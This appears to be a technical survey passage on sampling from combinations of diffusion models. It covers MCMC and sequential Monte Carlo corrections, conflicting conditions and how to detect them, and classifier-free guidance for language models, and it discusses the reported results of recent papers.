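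The third test used a classifier to guide an unconditional ImageNet model. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 19% of images with ordinary sampling, 66% with Langevin steps and 95% with HMC and the Metropolis test. FID was 30.5 for both ordinary sampling and HMC.

The mismatch between noisy and clean products can't explain all of these gains. With one cube, the conjunction rule reduces to ordinary conditional sampling, which has no mismatch to correct, yet this case improved the most in the table. The ImageNet test used $\gamma = 1$, where ordinary sampling would also be correct with exact networks. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from correcting errors from imperfect networks and finite steps. The toy test is better evidence that the sampler causes failures of composition.

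The more elaborate MCMC samplers can take five times as long as ordinary sampling. A lighter version was enough for what Du and colleagues call image tapestries, large scenes made from overlapping copies of the text-to-image model Imagen, each with its own prompt. They added two Langevin steps after each ordinary step except the last 16 of 256. Extra MCMC steps did not help when the combined distributions had no overlap, and their method failed to generate the product distribution in a two-dimensional example of this kind.

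### Weighting a population of samples

In *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary sampling steps and instead correct the population of samples, using a general technique called sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). They run many samples in parallel and track a weight for each one. At intervals they resample, copying samples with high weights and dropping samples with low ones. The fresh noise that DDPM adds at each step then makes the copies diverge.

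The weight comes from comparing two rates of change. The first is the rate at which the target density at each point must change as the noise falls, which follows from the equations for the separate models. The second is the rate at which the samples' density changes there as they drift along the combined score and spread out. The weights of the samples at that point change to make up any difference. The Feynman–Kac formula, a result from probability theory, guarantees that the weighted samples then follow the target.

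For guidance, a sample's weight is proportional to $e^w$, where

$$w = \frac{\gamma(\gamma-1)}{2}\int g_t^2\,\bigl\lVert \nabla\log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \nabla\log p_t(x_t)\bigr\rVert^2\,dt,$$

and $g_t^2$ is the noising rate, as before. At $\gamma = 1$, every sample has the same weight. The exponent is the one in Jiang and Ma's penalty for guided DDIM with the opposite sign, so the weight cancels that penalty.

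For a product of two models, the log-weight grows at $g_t^2$ times the inner product of the two scores, so a sample gains weight where both scores point the same way. For two copies of $N(0,1)$, the rate is proportional to $x^2$, so samples far from the centre gain the most weight. This reweighting raises the variance from DDPM's 1/3 to the correct 1/2.

With the usual noising processes, the computationally demanding terms in these calculations cancel or become constants. The weights then depend only on scores that the sampler has already computed, so each sample needs no extra network passes. The method still takes more computation because it must run many samples.

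### Results on particles, molecules and images

The most direct test of accuracy used a simulated system of 13 interacting particles. Skreta and colleagues trained a model at one temperature and sampled at a lower one, which is equivalent to raising the density to the power 2.5. They compared the distances between particles with those in reference samples. The correction reduced the error from 0.189 to 0.048, while a model trained at the lower temperature had an error of 0.103.

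For drug design, they multiplied two distributions of molecules, each conditioned on a different protein, to find molecules that might bind to both. They tested 14 pairs of proteins and used a docking program to predict how strongly each molecule would bind, where a lower score means stronger binding. With the product raised to the power 2, the correction improved the average score from −8.21 to −8.60 for the first protein and from −8.11 to −8.66 for the second. But the share of valid and unique molecules fell from 94% to 88%, and diversity also fell.

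With a power of 0.5, which reproduces an earlier method that averages the two scores, the correction made almost no difference to binding. The earlier method also did worse than expected, with only 25% of its molecules predicted to bind both proteins better than known binders, compared with 32% for a model conditioned on just one of the proteins. The choice of target distribution therefore mattered at least as much as how accurately it was sampled.

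The image test used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 16 images for each of eight prompts for two objects in two colours. One version of the correction ran 64 samples to produce each image. The other softened the weights, resampled only during part of the run, and generated 1,024 samples together, of which about 16 were distinct.

| Sampler | $\gamma$ | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 7.5 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
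| Corrected | 5.5 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Corrected, softened weights | 5.5 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The improvement on GenEval is large, but the comparison changes the guidance strength as well as the sampler. It also allows the corrected methods 64 samples per image and ordinary guidance only one. The softened version did best even though its weights no longer match the exact formula.

### When a few weights dominate

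Resampling copied a few of the 1,024 samples many times, so only about 16 distinct images remained. Skreta and colleagues found that the exact weights produced near-identical images even in large batches, so they softened the weights.

This loss of variety is hard to avoid for large images. A log-weight adds up contributions from every pixel and every step, so its spread tends to grow with the size of the image. If the log-weights follow a bell curve with variance $v$, a large population of $N$ samples carries about as much information as $Ne^{-v}$ independent samples. At $v = 4$, 64 samples are equivalent to about one independent sample.

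Resampling also makes the samples depend on one another, so a batch of 64 may contain 64 versions of one composition. To get independent images, Skreta and colleagues kept one image from each batch and started the next batch from new noise. At 100 steps and two predictions per step, each image took 12,800 network passes, compared with 200 for ordinary guidance.

### Targets other than products

Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, derive weights for almost any smooth function of several models' densities, provided its total is finite. One of their targets is

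$$\frac{p_1(x)}{1 + C\,p_2(x)},$$

which favours outputs that are probable under the first model and improbable under the second. It never exceeds $p_1(x)$, so it avoids the runaway totals that can result from dividing by a density.

The extra freedom requires more computation because the weight now depends on each model's density at the sample's position. This density starts from a known Gaussian and changes at every step. Updating it requires the divergence of the model's velocity field, which measures how fast nearby samples spread apart. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, an exact calculation would take 784 backward passes per model at each step, so Mattar and Freedman estimate the divergence from 10 random directions.

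With two overlapping Gaussians and 100,000 samples per model, the results closely matched the exact target. For a test on MNIST digits, Mattar and Freedman trained one model on ones and sixes and another on ones and sevens. The target above gave the highest weights to sixes, and swapping the models gave the highest weights to sevens. But each sample followed one of the original models, which could already draw the favoured digit, so the test mainly shows that the method ranks outputs correctly. Log-weights differed by thousands, so one model's samples received essentially all the probability. Mattar and Freedman list this concentration among the unsolved problems.

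### What more samples can guarantee

Strasman, Victorino Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, prove a limit on the error of a related group of samplers. They consider one diffusion model whose distribution is multiplied by a function that favours certain outputs, such as a classifier's probability. Leaving out most of the constants, the bound for $M$ samples has the form

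$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{A}{\sqrt M} + B_{\text{start}} + B_{\text{step}}\sqrt h + B_{\text{score}} + B_{\text{weight}},$$

where $h$ is the step size. The first term comes from using a finite number of samples, and halving it takes four times as many. The other terms come from the starting distribution, the finite steps, the network's errors and the approximate weights used to introduce the condition. Running more samples doesn't reduce any of these.

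The bound assumes that the learned score pulls distant samples back toward the centre, that the weights are positive and bounded, and that the data distribution is smooth and nonzero everywhere. Strasman and colleagues show that later steps reduce the effect of earlier errors, and in their toy experiment the earliest errors did the least harm. Their analysis doesn't cover products of several diffusion models, but the same limitation is likely to apply. The correctors of Skreta and colleagues assume exact scores, so with a learned network, even an unlimited population could converge to a slightly wrong distribution.

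### Cheaper energies

A network that outputs energies allows the Metropolis test and many kinds of weight, but such networks are hard to train. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (Thornton, Béthune and colleagues, 2025) trains an energy network to reproduce the predictions of an ordinary diffusion model that has already been trained. These predictions are averages, so they are a much steadier target than the usual single clean image, which varies widely for the same noisy input. The energy network also starts from the trained model's parameters.

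On CIFAR-10, the distilled energy model had an FID of 3.01, compared with 6.17 for an energy model trained in the usual way and 2.21 for the original diffusion model. Distillation therefore recovered most of the lost quality, though it requires an already trained diffusion model.

Thornton and colleagues then multiplied a model of male faces by a model of faces with glasses, using the energies to weight and resample a batch of 64. The pictures showed both attributes, but some faces appeared repeatedly. MCMC avoids this problem but takes extra steps that can't run in parallel. Running a few MCMC steps after each resampling can make the copies different again.

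### Combining different kinds of model

Each factor in a product can come from a different kind of model. *Product of Experts for Visual Generation* (Zhang, Murtuza-Lanier and colleagues, 2025) combines image and video generators with vision-language models and physics simulators. The generators provide scores for Langevin steps. A vision-language model has no usable score here, so the sampler uses it to rate the estimated final image and resamples according to the ratings.

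One task was to insert an object into a photograph in an exact pose. A model that follows depth maps controlled the object's shape, while an inpainting model kept the scene natural. Across 30 scenes, GPT-4o rated how well the results matched the text at 0.82 on average, compared with 0.44 for an earlier editing method. The two methods scored similarly on an automatic measure of visual quality. The earlier method received only a text description of the object, so part of the advantage came from the extra pose information.

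For complicated text prompts, a language model first divided the picture into regions with separate descriptions. The sampler combined the predictions for these regions, used a vision-language model to choose among 4 or 16 samples, and returned the highest-rated one. Loss of variety matters less here because the aim is to find one good picture, not to draw fairly from the product distribution. Generation took about four minutes per image on a current data-centre graphics card. Zhang and colleagues assume that the models are reasonably compatible and say that models that disagree strongly might need another sampling method or further training.

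### When the correction is worth its cost

The methods spend their extra computation in different ways.

| Method | Extra work for each sample | Samples run together | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed MCMC | Several passes per noise level | 1 | Samples stay independent |
| Annealed MCMC with a Metropolis test | As above, with an energy network at twice the compute and memory | 1 | Samples stay independent |
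| Feynman–Kac correctors | No extra passes | 64 per image | Near-copies within a batch |
| Generalised correctors | Backward passes to track each model's density | 100 for digits | A few weights can dominate |
| Distilled energies with resampling | Energy calculations | 64 for faces | Some repeated images |
| Products of visual models | Langevin steps and ratings by another model | 4 or 16 | One picture returned |

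Accurate sampling matters most when someone will use the samples to estimate probabilities, as in the 13-particle system. There, a wrong distribution gives wrong estimates of physical quantities even if every sample looks plausible.

Someone making a single picture usually has no such target in mind. They choose a guidance strength because they like the results, and that choice already allows for the sampler's error. Guided DDPM can act more strongly than its setting suggests, as in Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example. Correcting the sampler without changing the setting would then weaken the guidance, and a user who liked the original picture might think the new one is worse.

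Correction is also unnecessary when the ordinary sampler is already accurate, as it can be for conditions that act on separate features. Correction can make the samples worse when the formula defines a poor target. For example, if a badly chosen base made empty CLEVR scenes the most probable, a more accurate sampler would return empty scenes more often.

Extra computation for accurate sampling is easiest to justify when ordinary sampling often gets a combination wrong and a program can check the result, as with the positions of several objects. Even then, one could use the same computation to draw many ordinary samples and keep the best. Zhang and colleagues compared these two approaches for their text-to-image method, and in the examples they show, the images made by combining regional predictions followed the prompts better. Skreta and colleagues did not compare their corrected images with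 the best of 64 ordinary ones, so we can't tell from their test whether the weights or the extra attempts caused the improvement.

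## Conditions that conflict

A more accurate sampler brings outputs closer to the target distribution, but when conditions conflict, the target itself can be a poor one. Adding the predictions for each condition defines a target even if no good output meets every condition.

### A compromise between two Gaussians

Suppose outputs under one condition follow $N(-2,1)$ and outputs under another follow $N(2,1)$. Their scores, $-(x+2)$ and $-(x-2)$, add up to $-2x$. This is the score of $N(0, 0.5)$, so outputs from the product of the two densities cluster around 0. Under each condition alone, the density at 0 is only 14% of its peak.

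The summed score would be the same if both conditions were $N(0,1)$, or if their centres were at −4 and 4. For centres at $-a$ and $a$, the distance affects only the overlap integral,

$$\int p_1(x)\,p_2(x)\,dx = \frac{e^{-a^2}}{\sqrt{4\pi}}.$$

Dividing the product by this number makes its total probability one. Like any constant, it disappears from the gradient.

| Centres | Product | Overlap integral |
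|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | $N(0, 0.5)$ | 0.28 |
| −1 and 1 | $N(0, 0.5)$ | 0.10 |
| −2 and 2 | $N(0, 0.5)$ | 0.0052 |
| −4 and 4 | $N(0, 0.5)$ | 0.00000003 |

A sampler that follows the summed score gives the same outputs in every row, and the score doesn't indicate how bad the compromise is. The conjunction rule, which also divides by the overall distribution of outputs, has the same weakness. If that distribution is $N(0,5)$, centres at −2 and 2 give $N(0, 0.56)$.

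### Weights are not priorities

Giving the first condition a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1 produces $N(-1, 0.25)$, whose centre is still a quarter of the way from the first condition's centre to the second's. At weights of 9 and 1 the centre is −1.6, and no finite weight on the first condition brings it to −2.

The weights therefore determine how much a loss under one condition can be offset by a gain under another. If the first condition has three times the weight of the second, losing one unit of log-probability under the first is worthwhile if it gains more than three units under the second. A strict priority for the first condition would forbid that trade until the output met that condition.

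The effect of each weight also depends on how narrow its distribution is. If the second condition were $N(2, 0.25)$, weights of 3 and 1 would put the centre at 0.29, closer to the condition with the smaller weight. *ZODIAC* (2026), which uses diffusion to search for conflicts between control programs in mobile networks, describes a related failure called "gradient domination", in which one term overwhelms the others merely because its numbers are larger.

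Raising both weights doesn't help in the Gaussian example. Weights of 10 and 10 give $N(0, 0.05)$, a narrower distribution around the same compromise.

The result can be better when some outputs meet both conditions. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, train a small network for each condition to estimate the probability that a noisy image will end up meeting it. The sampler adds the gradients of the log-probabilities, as in classifier guidance. In one test on handwritten digits, the conditions were "even" and "greater than 5", and only 6 and 8 meet both. With weights of 10 on "even" and 5 on "greater than 5", 92.0% of the digits were even and 66.9% were greater than 5. Swapping the weights changed these figures to 85.2% and 74.0%. About 60% of digits met both conditions either way, so changing the ratio mainly traded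 one condition against the other.

A harder test on CIFAR-10 was to generate images with many red pixels and low colour saturation. About a quarter of the training images meet each condition, but only 1.28% meet both, compared with the 6.69% expected if the conditions were independent.

| Weight on each condition | Both met | Enough red | Low saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 31.4% | 15.1% |
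| 2 | 30.4% | 84.2% | 39.5% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 97.0% | 64.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 97.6% | 83.9% |

Equal weights gave unequal results, especially at low strength. Raising the weights worked, probably because the push toward each condition fades once an image is almost certain to meet it, which lets the other condition have more influence. The Gaussian scores, by contrast, keep pulling toward their own centres. In a related experiment, Jaiswal and Farooque gave every sample a push of the same average size instead of letting it vary between samples. At a weight of 10, the share of samples that met both conditions fell from 83.4% to 76.1%.

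### Both, either, or one before the other

A user might want both conditions satisfied, might accept either one, or might want the first satisfied and then the second as far as possible. For the two Gaussians, each request leads to a different result.

| Request | Result | What it needs besides the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $N(0, 0.5)$ | Nothing to run, but the overlap to judge the result |
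| Either | Half the outputs from each condition | The relative probability of the noisy sample under each condition |
| The second, with an average limit on distance from the first | $N(-1.12, 0.22)$ | A measurable limit, and a weight that adjusts to meet it |
| The second, with a limit on every output | $N(2,1)$ restricted to values below −1 | The probability that a noisy sample will end up within the limit |

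For "either", the second condition's score gets 98% of the weight at $x = 1$, so the sample moves toward 2 instead of 0. Mixing and adding noise give the same result in either order, so exact weights also avoid the mismatch that affects products.

Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, tested this on coloured digits and on Shapes3D, a collection of simple rendered scenes. They compared constant weights with weights based on estimated probabilities. For "either" requests whose two options exclude each other, the probability-based weights raised the share of correct images from 77.0% to 98.0% on digits and from 63.3% to 94.3% on Shapes3D. With constant weights, some images mixed the two options, and others were attempts to satisfy both.

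The rule for "both" adds the two scores and makes the same independence assumption as the conjunction rule. When the conditions exclude each other, the probability of meeting both is zero, so no correct score exists, but adding the two scores still gives the sampler a direction to follow.

Giving the first condition priority requires defining when it is met well enough. Suppose the outputs' average squared distance from −2 must be at most 1, and within that limit the outputs should stay as close as possible to $N(2,1)$, measured by KL divergence. The solution is still a weighted product, but the limit now determines the weights, which are 3.5 for the first condition and 1 for the second. If the second condition moves to $N(4,1)$, the first weight rises to 5.5 and the centre stays near −1.1. With fixed weights of 3 and 1, the centre would have moved from −1 to −0.5.

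In *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026) find such weights during generation. At each step, the sampler estimates the finished outputs, measures how far a batch violates the limit on average, and adjusts the weight for the next step. The network must take the weight as an input and learn the right score for a range of weights. Hadou and colleagues prove that the weight settles near its correct value, with an error that depends on the quality of the network and the estimates.

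One application is sharing power between users of a wireless network. Interference can prevent any single allocation from giving every user the required data rate, but alternating between allocations can meet all the requirements on average. Meeting a requirement only on average wouldn't suit someone who wants a single picture, since that picture could break the requirement even if the batch meets it.

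A limit on every output is stricter. Only about one output in 740 from $N(2,1)$ lies below −1, so generating freely and discarding the rest would be slow. Jaiswal and Farooque estimate probabilities that can be used to guide generation directly towards the permitted outputs. Without guidance, 1.7% of images met a strict version of their red-pixel condition, compared with between 95.5% and 99.0% with guidance. Guidance produced each acceptable image in about one fiftieth of the time needed with discarding.

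### Equal density under every condition

*The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024) introduced SuperDiff, which combines several diffusion models or several prompts for one model. SuperDiff keeps a running estimate of the sample's log-density under each condition. When the sampler takes its usual random steps, SuperDiff computes this estimate from only the scores and the step just taken, without extra passes through the network.

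For "and", SuperDiff uses weights that add to one and make all the log-densities change by the same amount at each step. It finds these weights by solving a small set of linear equations. For "or", it weights each score by the estimated density, as a mixture requires.

Equal density under both conditions can prevent one from dominating, but it does not guarantee a good output. In the Gaussian example, the only point with equal density is 0, which fits both conditions poorly.

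The main test of "and" used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 20 images for each of 20 pairs of concepts, such as a sunflower and a lemon. The baselines were an equal average of the two predictions and a single prompt such as "a sunflower that looks like a lemon". On each measure, an image's score was the lower of its scores for the two concepts.

| Method | CLIP similarity | ImageReward | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
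| Single prompt | 23.87 | −1.62 | 27.58 |
| Average of predictions | 24.23 | −1.57 | 32.48 |
| SuperDiff | 24.79 | −1.39 | 39.92 |

TIFA uses a model to answer questions about whether the image matches the text. SuperDiff did best on all three measures, but even its TIFA score for the weaker concept was below 40 out of 100. The test also counted blends as successes, such as a lemon that resembles a sunflower, which would not satisfy someone who wanted both objects on a table.

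The evidence from molecules is weaker. The product of the predicted binding scores for two target proteins, averaged over the ten best molecules, was 0.080 with SuperDiff, 0.073 with averaging and 0.071 with a joint prompt. The variation between runs was as large as 0.025.

To test "or", CIFAR-10 was split into two sets of five classes, and a separate model was trained on each. With random sampling, SuperDiff reached an FID of 4.00, while picking one of the two models at random for each image gave 3.99, so density estimates add little for a plain mixture.

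### Blends, omissions and contradictory prompts

Image models also fail on requests that are possible to satisfy. *TILT* (2026), which proposes a way to improve combinations of prompts, describes three recurring errors that remain. The model may copy an object, so that "a green bus and a purple microwave" becomes two buses. It may drop an object, such as the toothbrush from "a bus below a toothbrush". It may also fuse objects or swap their attributes, as with an animal with a horse's body and a giraffe's coat.

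The type of error depends partly on the concepts. *FreeBlend* (2025), a paper on deliberate blending, reports that a dog and a cat usually merge into a new animal, or one of them dominates. An aeroplane and a bird are harder to blend, and the result tends to look mostly like one of them. Tables and chairs often appear side by side because they belong in the same scene.

Conditions other than text can conflict too. *AtteConDA* (2026) shows distorted pictures from models that follow a depth map together with an edge map or a colour image. When two controls apply to the same region, one can cancel the other.

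*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik et al., 2025) distinguishes direct contradictions from contextual ones. A girl smiling and frowning at the same time is a direct contradiction because she can't do both. A butterfly in a beehive is a contextual one. It is possible, but the model associates butterflies with flowers and tends to draw the butterfly on a flower instead. Given the prompt "a woman writing with a dart", the model drew a pen. Both "writing" and "dart" had strong attention links to the area around the hand, but the links for "writing" were stronger.

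They measured the problem on 40 contradictory prompts and on 100 difficult prompts from an existing collection of strange scenes. GPT-4o rated how well three images per prompt matched the text, on a scale from 20 to 100. FLUX.1-dev scored 57.2 on the first set and 44.3 on the second, compared with 93.5 on simple prompts. The score on the second set is low partly because its prompts were chosen for being difficult.

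Their remedy is to change the prompt during generation. For "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the full prompt produces a night scene with a moon from the earliest steps. Starting with a prompt for a dog and a bird sets up a daytime layout, and switching to the original prompt later turns the animals into a wolf and a bat. A language model writes the temporary prompts and chooses when to switch. The method raised the FLUX scores to 66.2 and 62.1, and people judged its images a better match for the prompt than ordinary FLUX images 81% of the time.

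The method works because the final prompt describes a possible image, which only the model's associations prevent it from drawing. It has no comparable solution for a direct contradiction such as a smiling frown. Of the failures that Huberman and colleagues analysed, about 63% came from an unsuitable temporary prompt, and another third came from things FLUX could not draw even with a good one.

### Detecting a conflict

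The summed score doesn't show how much the conditions overlap, so a conflict has to be detected from the separate predictions or the finished output. An obvious candidate for a signal is the angle between the directions in which the conditions push. *Triadic Dynamics Aware Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2026) measured this angle while a model enlarged low-resolution images. The push that kept the result consistent with the input and the push from classifier-free guidance partly opposed each other during the early steps.

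In *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the angle between the pushes to decide when to correct the guidance. The conflict score is one minus their average cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 for identical directions to 2 for opposite ones. When the score is high, a small trained network replaces part of the summed push.

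They tested this on flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. In a two-dimensional test, two classifiers each guided samples toward a label. With ordinary summed guidance, 94.0% and 89.0% of samples stayed within the data distribution when the labels matched, but only 71.7% did when they differed. The correction raised the 71.7% to 93.8%, and every sample had the requested labels. Samples that fit both the labels and the data distribution therefore existed, and the conflict was in the directions the sampler followed to reach them.

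In a simulated robot task, the base model always succeeded at stacking cubes when there were no extra requirements. Adding obstacles and requiring smooth movement cut the success rate to 9% with summed guidance, and the correction raised it to 61%. Another test, on faces, included the contradictory pair "sad" and "happy", but the main results average it with two compatible pairs.

These experiments test the whole correction, not how well the score predicts failure. The mathematics gives two reasons for caution:

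- Conditions that act on separate features push at right angles. They get a score of 1, though they can combine perfectly.
- At the peak of a product of two conditions, the weighted scores cancel, so they point in opposite directions unless both are zero. This happens for $N(-0.1,1)$ and $N(0.1,1)$ as well as for centres at −2 and 2. The size of the opposing scores separates the two cases, since it is 0.1 in one and 2 in the other.

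Checking the output against each condition separately is more direct. Yu and Gao (2025), in *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores*, estimate the lift, $\log[p(x \mid c)/p(x)]$. As with diffusion classifiers, the estimate depends on how well the model predicts added noise with and without the condition. They accept a sample for "both" only if the lift is positive for every condition, and for "either" if at least one lift is positive. The check can reuse predictions from composable diffusion, so it needs no extra passes. Yu and Gao report better matches to the conditions on two-dimensional data, CLEVR scenes and text-to-image prompts. For the text-to-image prompts, they use the check mainly to detect missing objects.

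In the Gaussian example, if outputs in general follow $N(0,5)$, the lift at 0 is −1.2 for both conditions. No value of $x$ has a positive lift for both, so the check would correctly reject every output. But if outputs in general followed $N(0,100)$, the lift at 0 would be 0.3 for both, and the compromise at 0 would pass. A positive lift means only that the condition makes an output more probable, which is easy to achieve when outputs vary very widely.

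A drop in SuperDiff's running densities under one or all of the conditions could give an earlier warning of a conflict, though its experiments used the densities to set the weights, not to detect conflicts. The model's internal activations could also give a warning. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that the activations for a prompt's words contain information about whether the picture has left something out.

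One might also expect the sample weights used by Skreta and colleagues to collapse onto a few samples when conditions conflict. The Gaussian example shows why this need not happen. With noise of variance $t$ added, the log-weights for centres at −2 and 2 grow at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{x^2 - 4}{(1+t)^2},$$

compared with $x^2/(1+t)^2$ when both centres are at 0. The conflict lowers every log-weight by the same amount, and resampling compares the samples only with one another, so it has no effect on which ones survive.

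The average weight before this comparison does show the conflict. Over the whole run, the extra term adds up to −4, and $e^{-4}$ (about 0.018) is exactly the ratio between the two overlap integrals. This is an inference from the formula and has not been tested as a way to detect conflicts. It would be hard to use for large images, where a few samples can dominate the average even without a conflict.

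## Steering language models with guidance and with activation vectors

A language model gives a probability for every next token, so guidance can be applied to text almost unchanged. The model runs twice on the text so far, once with the prompt and once without, and guidance amplifies the difference between the two sets of log-probabilities. A steering vector avoids the second run by adding a fixed direction to the model's activations. At the last layer, the two methods differ only in how they obtain the direction they add.

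### Guidance on the next token

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the image formula to next-token log-probabilities. With $x_{<i}$ for the text so far, $c$ for the prompt and $w$ for a candidate token, the guided log-probability is

$$\log p(w \mid x_{<i}) + \gamma\,\bigl[\log p(w \mid x_{<i}, c) - \log p(w \mid x_{<i})\bigr],$$

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. An image model has to learn the blank condition during training. A language model can already continue text that has no prompt, so Sanchez and colleagues simply deleted everything in the prompt except its last token.

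At $\gamma = 1.5$, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. The much larger PaLM-540B scored 77.9%. Most other short-answer tests also improved, but all 15 models got worse at WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Sanchez and colleagues have no explanation for this. Because guidance doubles the computation, they also compared it with using a model twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of nine tasks. Guidance did better on two of the other four, and the larger model did better on the remaining two.

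In code generation, steering reduces the variety of a model's outputs. One experiment measured how many of 164 programming tasks a small model, CodeGen-350M, could solve in one attempt and in 100.

| $\gamma$ | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

Weak guidance slightly improved the model's success in one attempt, which depends on how good a typical answer is. It reduced success in 100 attempts, which also depends on how much the answers vary. Without guidance, the model occasionally solved some tasks that it never solved with guidance. In a separate test on another model, guidance lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7. It also changed the order of the most likely tokens, so it did more than sharpen the existing distribution.

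The reference prediction can come from another prompt instead of no prompt. In a study with 71 voters, Sanchez and colleagues subtracted the prediction for a chatbot's default instructions from the prediction for edited ones, such as a request for a sad response. At $\gamma = 3$, voters thought the guided answer followed the edited instructions better in 75% of comparisons with ordinary sampling. Relevance to the user's question did not decline until $\gamma = 4$.

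*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of reference with five newer models. At $\gamma = 2$, accuracy on IFEval, a collection of instructions that a program can check, rose by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points in all five models. At $\gamma = 3$, accuracy fell below the unguided level in four of them.

In another test, the instructions limited the model to one subject. For Llama-3.1-8B, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 3 increased refusals of ordinary off-topic questions from 18% to 81%, but acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 99% to 44%. (The paper's text describes this acceptance as stable or rising, but its table shows a fall in all five models.)

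In a third test, models had to imitate a student who is bad at mathematics. Without guidance, Qwen-2.5-14B still answered 91% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% at $\gamma = 2$ and 11% at $\gamma = 3$. When the same model played a good student, its accuracy also fell at $\gamma = 3$, from 92.5% to 75.5%, so some of the drop in the weak-student role may reflect general damage to the model's performance rather than better imitation. Dong and colleagues always took the most likely token, so their results don't show how guidance affects the variety of outputs.

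Despite these gains, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that language-model systems have not widely adopted guidance at run time.

### Why token-by-token guidance misses its target

For whole texts, the formula suggests the tilted distribution $p(x \mid c)^\gamma\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}$. A sampler that guides one token at a time produces a different distribution, even with exact probabilities and no noise.

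Suppose a text has two tokens. The first is A or B, each with probability 0.5, with or without the prompt. After A, the two possible second tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 with the prompt, and 0.5 each without it. After B, they have probability 0.5 each, with or without the prompt.

The first token has the same probabilities with and without conditioning on $c$, so guidance at $\gamma = 2$ still picks A half the time. The tilted distribution instead weights each complete text by $p(x \mid c)^2/p(x)$.

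| Text | With the prompt | Without it | Weight | Tilted probability | Token-by-token guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then first option | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| A, then second option | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| B, then first option | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 18.9% | 25% |
| B, then second option | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 18.9% | 25% |

Under the tilted distribution, the first token is A 62% of the time, because A can lead to a text that is distinctive of the prompt. Token-by-token guidance can't account for this when sampling the first token, but it gives the correct probabilities for the second token after A.

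The gap grows with length. If ten tokens follow instead of one, each with the same probabilities as before, A has a probability of more than 99% under the tilted distribution but still 50% under token-by-token guidance.

The error comes from making the probabilities add to one at every token. At position $i$, this means dividing by

$$Z_i = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<i}, c)^\gamma\, p(w \mid x_{<i})^{1-\gamma}.$$

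The finished texts therefore follow the tilted distribution divided by the product of all the $Z_i$. In the example, $Z_2$ is 1.64 after A and 1 after B, and this difference accounts for the whole error. If the predictions with and without the prompt are close,

$$\log Z_i \approx \frac{\gamma(\gamma-1)}{2} \sum_w \frac{\bigl[p(w \mid x_{<i}, c) - p(w \mid x_{<i})\bigr]^2}{p(w \mid x_{<i})}.$$

Dividing by $Z_i$ thus penalises texts with positions where the two predictions disagree. Jiang and Ma's formula for guided DDIM contains a similar penalty, with the same factor $\gamma(\gamma-1)/2$. The error comes from tilting after adding noise in diffusion models, and from normalising before the text is complete in language models.

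The normalisers $Z_i$ are easy to overlook. Sanchez and colleagues multiply the guided token probabilities together and treat the result as proportional to the tilted distribution. This would hold only if the product of the $Z_i$ were the same for every text. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Progress by Pieces* for models that generate images token by token, shortly after noting that the corresponding claim about diffusion models is generally incorrect.

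A similar gap appears when one sharpens a distribution without a condition. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately, is not the same as raising the probability of whole texts to a power. Raising whole texts to a power favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while lowering the temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) expresses the missing factor as a correction that accounts for how the text may continue and disappears at the last token.

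Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that in real text, multiplying two predictions token by token can give very different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and combined the two predictions to find people who fit both. Multiplying token by token favoured bland completions such as "a great guy", which begin with words that suit either opening, whereas multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured answers such as "Carl Sagan".

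They then scored 200 completions with a single prompt that asked for a physicist and author. The whole-text product correlated with these scores at 0.958, and the token-by-token product at 0.090. The test used one pair of prompts on an old model, but it shows that the two calculations can rank the same texts very differently.

They correct this by weighting and resampling partial texts with sequential Monte Carlo, which also corrects diffusion samplers. For guidance, the weight of a partial text would be the product of its $Z_i$, which the sampler has to compute anyway. Chan and colleagues found that more samples can improve both accuracy and results on practical tasks.

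### Guidance in language models that use diffusion

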